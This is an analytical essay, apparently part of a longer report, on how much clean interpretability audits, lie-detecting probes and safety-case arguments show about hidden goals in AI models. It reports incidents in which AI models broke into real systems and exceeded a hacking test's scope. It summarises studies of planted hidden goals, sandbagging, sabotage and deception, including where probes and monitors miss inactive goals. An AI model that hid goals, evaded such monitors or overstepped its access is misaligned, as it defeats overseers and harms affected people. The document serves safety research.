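One good example can show that a feature exists, but to show that nothing dangerous is present, researchers have to allow for goals nobody has thought of. Those goals might take forms that the researchers' tools can't read, or become active only in situations nobody has tried. A complete explanation of the model would show whether any are present, but nobody has one for a large model, so the strength of the claim depends on how good the search was. This claim matters most for a high-stakes release because the decision rule depends on the probability that the model is dangerous.

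### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose an audit finds a hidden goal 80% of the time when there is one, and gives a clean result 95% of the time when there is none. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 in favour of safety. It would cut a 10% chance of a hidden goal to about 2.3%, which is low enough to justify a release whose possible loss is 40 times its gain.

If the loss is 1,000 times the gain, the same prior calls for a ratio of about 111. Three independent clean audits fall just short, at 107, and four are more than enough, at 509. (A safe model would pass all four only 81% of the time, so the developer would also have some false alarms to investigate.)

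The ratio grows so fast because the audits are independent. Suppose instead that one hidden goal in ten is of a kind no audit can detect, perhaps because all the auditors use the same tools. Each audit still catches 80% of hidden goals overall, but repeating it now helps very little.

| Clean audits | Ratio if misses are independent | Ratio if 10% of goals escape every audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
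| 2 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 107 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 509 | 8.1 |

The fourth clean result slightly weakens the evidence of safety. If a model that has passed three audits has a hidden goal, it is almost certainly one that no audit can detect. A model with such a goal will always pass the fourth audit, whereas a safe model has a 5% chance of a false alarm. As with red-teaming, the blind spot limits the ratio, here to 10 even with no false alarms. To reach 111, the audits' shared blind spot would have to cover fewer than about one in 111 hidden goals.

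Using several methods helps only if they miss different things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe aimed at a given kind was among the three best at detecting it. But many probes also detected several other kinds well, which suggests that they partly rely on the same signal. If so, they may fail together when that signal is missing.

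### Searching for planted goals

The 80% and 95% in the example are invented. To measure real rates, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask people who haven't been told the goal to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded in Anthropic's 2025 exercise. That is close to the example's 80%, but with only four teams, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

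Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that the agent succeeded 13% of the time alone and 42% when many copies pooled their findings. The interpretability tools and the data search were essential to its successes. If a search finds a goal only 42% of the time, a clean result has a ratio of at most 1.7, even if there are no false alarms. The researchers had also developed the agent on the same puzzle, which may have inflated its score.

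Sheshadri and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, 56 in all. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, only one of which had to be right.

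The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model, by using another AI to write many different openings for the model to continue. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

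Sometimes the investigator had the right clue and didn't use it. One model cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An interpretability tool picked out features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another technique, meant to make models more honest, often made them admit to faults they didn't have. A better investigator might get much more out of the same tools.

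The tools also tended to do poorly on the same models. Average success was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Shared weaknesses like this make repeated audits less valuable. All 56 models had something to find, so the experiment can't measure how often the tools raise false alarms.

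*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. In this exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, a team of three or four people examined five models, two of which hid their ability in some tests. In the first round, the team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations. It caught one of the two but missed the other, and it wrongly accused all three harmless models. In the second round, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team found the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

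The opposing team had made detection difficult by giving models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that set off the probes. The probes did flag one of the deceptive models across many tests, but the investigators didn't know how far to trust them. Taylor and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates.

Ordinary behavioural audits can work well when a model isn't hiding its misbehaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without concealing it. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models, the three saboteurs and two harmless ones. One researcher reviewed the results and identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores had exposed only one of the saboteurs.

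In a later exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic reports that its monitoring did detect it. The audit's failure is worrying because probes have a similar weakness. They read a model's activations on a particular input, so they may find nothing if that input doesn't bring out the hidden goal.

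### Probes for lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on up to about 153,000 transcripts from a collection in which half contained a knowing falsehood. They then tried similar probes on eight models with planted goals they denied having. The probes had to separate these lies from honest denials of goals the models didn't have. Nobody could do this from the text alone, because the same denial can be true of one model and false of another.

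Probes like this are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 50%. The probes scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues think this last model may not have believed it had the goal of underperforming. Its score rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

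A simpler method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to admitting and to denying that it had lied. Its median score was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe, so reading the activations brought no clear advantage in this test.

The advantage was larger when they monitored agents for sabotage. Their strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7% in one set of tasks, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a leading text monitor. AUROC can understate such a difference because it averages over every alarm setting, including ones with too many false alarms to be usable.

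*AgentDecept* (2026) shows the same problem. A probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 97.9%, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. The probe read one model's activations while that model replayed another model's work, so probes on the deceptive model itself might do better. The table uses these results, and two from *Telling FIBS*, to show how much evidence a clean result provides.

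| Test | Lies or falsified work caught | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted goal, active | 94% | 2% | 16 |
| Same planted goal, inactive | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| *AgentDecept*, looser setting | 56.8% | 2% | At most 2.3 |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter setting | 18.9% | 1% | At most 1.2 |

The first two rows describe a single model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. When the instructions identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught nearly all of the model's denials. When the user was identified as a free user, the probe's detection rate was no higher than its false alarm rate. In that setting, the model may in some sense have believed its own denial. A developer who tested only the free version would get a clean result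 even from an excellent probe, but that result would not be evidence that the model was safe.

### Whether planted goals resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted goals is useful only if a goal that arises by accident would be about as hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted goals are easier to find, because a little extra training on one behaviour changes a small part of the model that tools can read. Taylor and colleagues think their test could be either harder or easier than a real case. It could be harder because they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason in writing about when to do it, and investigators had no such reasoning to read. It could be easier because a model that hides its ability to serve its own goals might resist retraining better than one whose ability is locked behind a simple password.

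Hollinsworth and colleagues studied a more realistic case. Chinese models often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, so the researchers didn't have to plant the falsehoods. Their probes had an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest of the six models they tested. But they had two advantages that an auditor looking for an unknown goal lacks. They kept only the answers that an AI judge found most clearly true or false, and they knew in advance which subjects to ask about.

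Anthropic has also used realistic versions of its own training methods to train four models to misbehave. Its automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than comparable models without the planted problem. A brief manual review found serious deception in all four, but it found concerning behaviour in the four comparison models too, though less of it. A company auditing a real new model may have no such comparison to show how much concerning behaviour is normal.

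### What a formal guarantee costs

A mathematical proof covers every case, so it doesn't depend on how good a search was. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried to derive such proofs from explanations of how small models work. Each model had a single layer and only had to find the largest number in a short list.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method. Researchers write a program that uses the model's internal settings and a proposed explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. A more faithful explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter calculation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the guarantee may still be correct but too low to be useful, such as "at least 0%". Researchers can therefore use the method to measure how complete an explanation is.

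If a task is small enough, a computer can check every input. For example, there are about 17 million possible lists of four whole numbers between 1 and 64. But the number of possible 1,000-word prompts from a 50,000-word vocabulary has about 4,700 digits, so a proof about a language model has to rely almost entirely on understanding how the model works rather than checking each input.

The main obstacle was the small errors that remain in an explanation. Suppose an explanation has 100 parts, each wrong by up to one unit in an unknown direction. In practice the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a total of perhaps ten units, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 100. As models grow, this worst-case total can become so large that the guarantee is worthless. *Compact Proofs* suggests settling for arguments about typical cases, but that would give up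 the certainty that made a proof attractive.

These proofs were also about accuracy on a task with a known right answer. To prove that a model has no hidden goal, someone would first need to define "hidden goal" mathematically.

### Amodei's hope and Nanda's doubt

Amodei has argued that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge a model has. At present, he observes, developers learn that a jailbreak exists only when someone finds it. He also thinks opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes uses, because nobody can fully set limits on a model's behaviour.

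Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is much less hopeful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to judge the safety of superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". He wants developers to treat interpretability as one of several layers of defence. He thinks people turned to it partly because they saw the flaws in behavioural tests, but then failed to hold it to the same standard.

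By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team would focus on work it could test on existing models. He is enthusiastic about some of the results, and told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert to probes".

Amodei and Nanda could both be right, because Amodei is describing what better interpretability could do and Nanda is describing what current research is likely to deliver. The experiments so far favour Nanda's view of how to use interpretability today. A probe with a likelihood ratio of 16 would be a very useful layer, but only for a goal that is active during the test. None of these experiments comes close to showing that a large model contains nothing dangerous.

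### How Anthropic uses it in release decisions

In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability" work as one of six reasons for its claim that the model couldn't undermine the company's alignment assessment. In April, when it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, it said it was "further reassured" by such work on recent models, though it had done only a limited amount.

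The April report gives a rough idea of how important some of this evidence was. To deal with the risk that the model behaves well only in tests, Anthropic relied mainly on watching staff use it for real work. It described the steering results as "some evidence" and hadn't used steering in its most realistic audits. But readers can't tell whether steering halved Anthropic's estimate of the risk or barely changed it. It would help if the company reported, with each clean result, how often the same method had detected planted goals and how often it had wrongly flagged harmless models.

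Interpretability has been better at finding problems than at ruling them out. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, researchers regularly found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment when the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint. In June, Anthropic reported similar evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. These findings help researchers interpret bad behaviour they have already seen, which is easier than searching for a goal that has never shown in the model's behaviour.

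The summary also describes a 24-hour check before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent. Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments and found no coherent misaligned goals. They missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only later.

Anthropic justified its next releases partly by comparing them with earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in its summary that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low risk, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low, citing a series of disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests.

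## How confidence in a whole safety argument depends on its parts

Before a release, a company has to combine its capability tests, red-teaming, audits and monitoring into a single judgment. The evidence never makes the smaller claims in a safety case certain, and doubt about any of them adds to doubt about the main claim.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how much this matters for part of the UK template for arguing that a model can't help with serious hacking. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. An analyst first checks that the main claim would follow if all the smaller claims were true, then considers how probable those claims are.

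The probabilities have to come from somebody's judgment. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise, often several times. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models, so that anyone could rerun the procedure and read the reasoning. This makes the estimates easier to check but not necessarily more accurate. Ten copies of a model may agree because they all make the same mistake, and rerunning the procedure would repeat it.

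### Adding up seven doubts

The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to hold. Barrett and colleagues combined them in two ways. The "sum of doubts" method subtracts each confidence level from 100% and adds up what is left. For 95% confidence overall, the seven doubts can total at most 5%:

7 × d = 5%, so d ≈ 0.71%, or 99.29% confidence in each part.

The "product" method multiplies the seven confidence levels:

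c^7 = 0.95, so c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927, or 99.27% confidence in each part.

Both come to about 99.3%. The two methods differ more when the parts are weaker.

| Confidence in each of seven parts | Overall, by sum of doubts | Overall, by product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 48% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Multiplying the confidence in each part of a safety argument gives the correct overall confidence only if the doubts about the parts are independent. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% doesn't require independence, and gives the lowest overall confidence that the individual figures allow.

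Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers would find it very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in claims that depend on the future, such as whether attackers will find better techniques. A complete safety case has many more than seven parts, and with 50, each would need about 99.9% for the whole to reach 95%. Even 95% is a modest target when the argument is about preventing a catastrophe. In the example near the start, a developer had to be 99.99% sure of its argument to bring the average risk down to one in ten million a year. With seven parts, it would need about 99.9986% confidence in each.

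A developer can more easily reach high confidence in a safety argument by claiming less. It will be more confident that the chance of a billion dollars of damage is below 1% than that there is no risk. But the decision-maker then has to accept a risk of up to 1% as well as the remaining doubt about the argument.

### Claims that must all hold, and safeguards of which one is enough

Safeguards combine in the opposite way. If any one of three filters can stop an attack, the attacker has to get past all three. The table compares three such filters, each assumed to fail 10% of the time, with seven claims that are each 95% certain.

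| How the failures are related | Chance that all seven claims hold | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 0.1% |
| Always occur together | 95% | 10% |
| Never occur together | 65% | 0% |

If the seven claims depend on the same assumption, they tend to be wrong on the same occasions, so all seven are right more often than they would be if they were independent. A developer who multiplies their probabilities will therefore tend to underrate the whole argument. But if safeguards share a weakness, multiplying their failure rates makes them look far more reliable together than they are.

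Barrett and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help. If each of the seven claims has two independent arguments, and a claim fails only when both of its arguments do, 92% confidence in each argument is enough for about 96% overall. But if each claim also has a 2% chance that a single flaw ruins both its arguments, overall confidence can't exceed 87%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

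Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) made a more general point about very small risks in *Probing the Improbable*. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the probability was minuscule. Ord and colleagues replied that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and that the probability we care about has two parts:

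P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the estimate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation that lowered the estimate to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

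A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers, which gives only a minimum for the share that are flawed, because many mistakes never lead to a retraction. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which the bomb's designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

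The weak point of the method is estimating the risk if the argument is flawed. That risk isn't 100%, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. It is whatever we would have estimated without the argument, which for a new technology may be little more than a guess. Still, a developer can use the formula to decide what to work on. Adding a second, independent argument with the same one in a thousand chance of a flaw would reduce the overall risk in the example to about two in a billion.

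### How Anthropic divided the risk of misalignment

Anthropic used an argument of this kind in its August 2026 risk report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. One section lists eight ways a catastrophe could result from a model deliberately misusing its access to an organisation's systems, for example by sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself to outside computers. The section does not cover unintentional mistakes.

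Anthropic defines the risk as the total harm to be expected after safeguards, and divides it by the kind of misalignment. The company may already know about the misalignment, or it may not. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in a few. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards don't prevent.

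| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It does occur, but the expected harm is "low" | Catastrophe "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | Catastrophe "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | Catastrophe "likely to be mitigated" |

The last two claims in the argument are that the list of eight pathways is sufficient and that the risk of somebody deliberately engineering misalignment is low.

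Mowshowitz calls the multiplication an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the factors. Separating the factors does at least show readers where they might disagree. Mowshowitz disagrees about the safeguards against pervasive misalignment, because the company probably would not have prevented the effects of misalignment it had failed to detect. The third factor therefore has to be estimated for cases where detection has already failed. He also doubts that the list of eight pathways is sufficient. Anthropic prepared its defences with those pathways in mind, so success against them is poor evidence about a danger nobody listed.

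The argument that safeguards would stop a catastrophe depends on four steps all holding, though one of them has repeated chances to succeed. Anthropic expects that a model would have to make many harmful attempts, that many of them would happen where the company is monitoring, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then be able to stop the harm. If each step has an independent 90% chance of holding, all four hold 66% of the time. The third step may be more likely to hold than that. If monitors have an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten attempts. But the misses may not be independent, because a model that had found an unmonitored system could make all ten attempts there.

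### The claim that the others depend on

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably cannot deliberately undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic says the models are poor at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, at disguising their actions and at choosing safe moments to misbehave. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he worries that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. According to him, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

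Anthropic supports its judgment that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given its experiments with training models to misbehave, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained these particular models, and "unlikely" given its alignment assessment.

Four moderate arguments can combine into a strong one. Suppose we start from even odds. We read "unlikely" as an argument that would lower the chance to 20% by itself, and "somewhat unlikely" as one that would lower it to a third. The four likelihood ratios are then 4, 2, 2 and 4. If the arguments are independent, the ratios multiply to 64, which lowers the chance to about 1.5%.

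But all four rely to some extent on Anthropic noticing misalignment if it were there. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it wouldn't notice, in which case none of the four arguments is worth anything and the chance stays at 50%. The overall figure becomes

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 6.4%.

More than three quarters of the remaining risk now comes from the one shared assumption. Anthropic recognises the problem, and the first limitation it lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

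### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had already reported an increase in risk without changing its overall rating. In February 2026, it called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, it called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed a significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but thought they would be unacceptable with more capable models.

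In August, the grade rose to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company concluded that its claims still supported "very low" for the pathways it had analysed, but chose "low" because it had become more uncertain.

That is consistent with the formula from *Probing the Improbable*. In the example, suppose the incidents raise the chance that Anthropic would fail to notice misalignment from 10% to 20%. The four arguments, taken at face value, still give 1.5%, but the overall chance rises from 6.4% to about 11%. A company can become more worried without finding a mistake in any particular step, because it has learned that its reasoning is less reliable than it thought.

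Mowshowitz points out a simpler reason for the higher grade. Anthropic rates the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so Anthropic couldn't consistently rate the overall risk "very low".

The incidents do bear on whether Anthropic would notice a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Mowshowitz says it began this review only after events at OpenAI. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million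 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

The evidence was in the transcripts for months and nobody had looked at it, so none of this shows that the models were good at hiding. "We would have seen it" requires both that a model can't conceal its misbehaviour and that somebody is checking. Anthropic's first claim covers only the first condition. The later search provides real reassurance about the second, at least for the transcripts it covered.

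Anthropic also published the report before reviewing the transcripts from a UK AI Security Institute hacking test. Ten days earlier, on August 4, the institute had disclosed that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. Internet access was deliberate in those tests, so the configuration mistake can't explain the behaviour. Because the institute caught it, the behaviour is stronger evidence about known misalignment than about covert capabilities, so it was odd for Anthropic to rate the harm from known misalignment as low before reading the transcripts.

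Outsiders have had limited means of checking the individual claims in a safety argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only this access can test whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but they must take many of the facts on trust.

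### What "very unlikely" means

Anthropic defines terms such as "pervasive" and "severe", but it does not appear to give a numerical range for "very unlikely" or "low". Other institutions do give ranges, but they differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very unlikely" for probabilities up to 10%. In the standard for American intelligence reports, the same term means 5% to 20%. A 15% risk is therefore "very unlikely" under the intelligence standard but only "unlikely" under the IPCC's.

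The differences are even larger when a term isn't defined. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalls that his office warned in 1951 of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

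Publishing a table of definitions isn't enough to fix this. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. Even readers who had the official definitions tended to choose probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. They did better when the numerical range appeared beside the probability word in the sentence.

Multiplying vague probabilities makes the vagueness worse. If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 2% and another takes it to mean 20%, their estimates differ by a factor of ten. If an argument multiplies three "unlikely" factors, the first reader gets eight in a million and the second gets eight in a thousand. Anthropic's terms also describe different quantities, since "very unlikely" is a probability and "low" is an amount of expected harm. Readers have to choose numbers before they can multiply these terms, so two readers could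 accept every claim in the report and still disagree about whether the total is low.

### What safety engineers would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, criticises AI safety cases for a different reason. In established practice, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for release, when the argument tends to be that testers looked for problems and found none. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and testing it, for instance against bird strikes, is only one step.

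A safety case written at the end can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the work into separate cases for stages such as early training, because a choice at one stage affects the others. They note that the UK hacking template gives evidence for one of its main claims, that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but omits the argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

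Their proposal would help with shared blind spots, because a record of how a company trained a model is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a test that the model recognised. But AI developers often don't know which training decisions make a model trustworthy, whereas engine designers know why a thicker blade is stronger. Anthropic's report includes an argument of the recommended kind, based on how the company trained these particular models, but it is one of the two arguments that reached only "somewhat unlikely". Evidence from development is worth collecting now, but it can't currently justify as much confidence as it does in aviation.

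Feakins and colleagues prefer flexible arguments to fixed rules, and criticise a proposal to turn AI safety cases into hard standards. Their approach can still include a limit on risk, because they count setting an acceptable level of risk among the normal steps of risk management. The flexibility concerns how a developer meets that limit.

### Whether the numbers mislead

Some safety engineers think confidence calculations do more harm than good. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2017) reviewed the proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that supporters usually relied on an example where the method gave a plausible answer, and showed that the methods can also give implausible ones. They wanted much more validation before anyone used the methods to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

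Barrett and colleagues largely agree that credible figures are very hard to get. They still recommend trying, because the attempt makes people look for the doubts that matter most. They suggest that outsiders search for flaws, then rank them by how likely they are to be real, how much they would damage the argument and how much work they would take to resolve.

Rough numbers are good enough for that job. In the misalignment example, with a 20% chance that Anthropic wouldn't notice a problem, the overall figure was about 11%. Doubling the likelihood ratios of all four supporting arguments would lower it only to about 10%, while halving the chance of not noticing would lower it to 6.4%. Every input is invented, and a result of 6.4% would not justify releasing a model, but a wide range of inputs would lead to the same decision about where to spend the next month of work.
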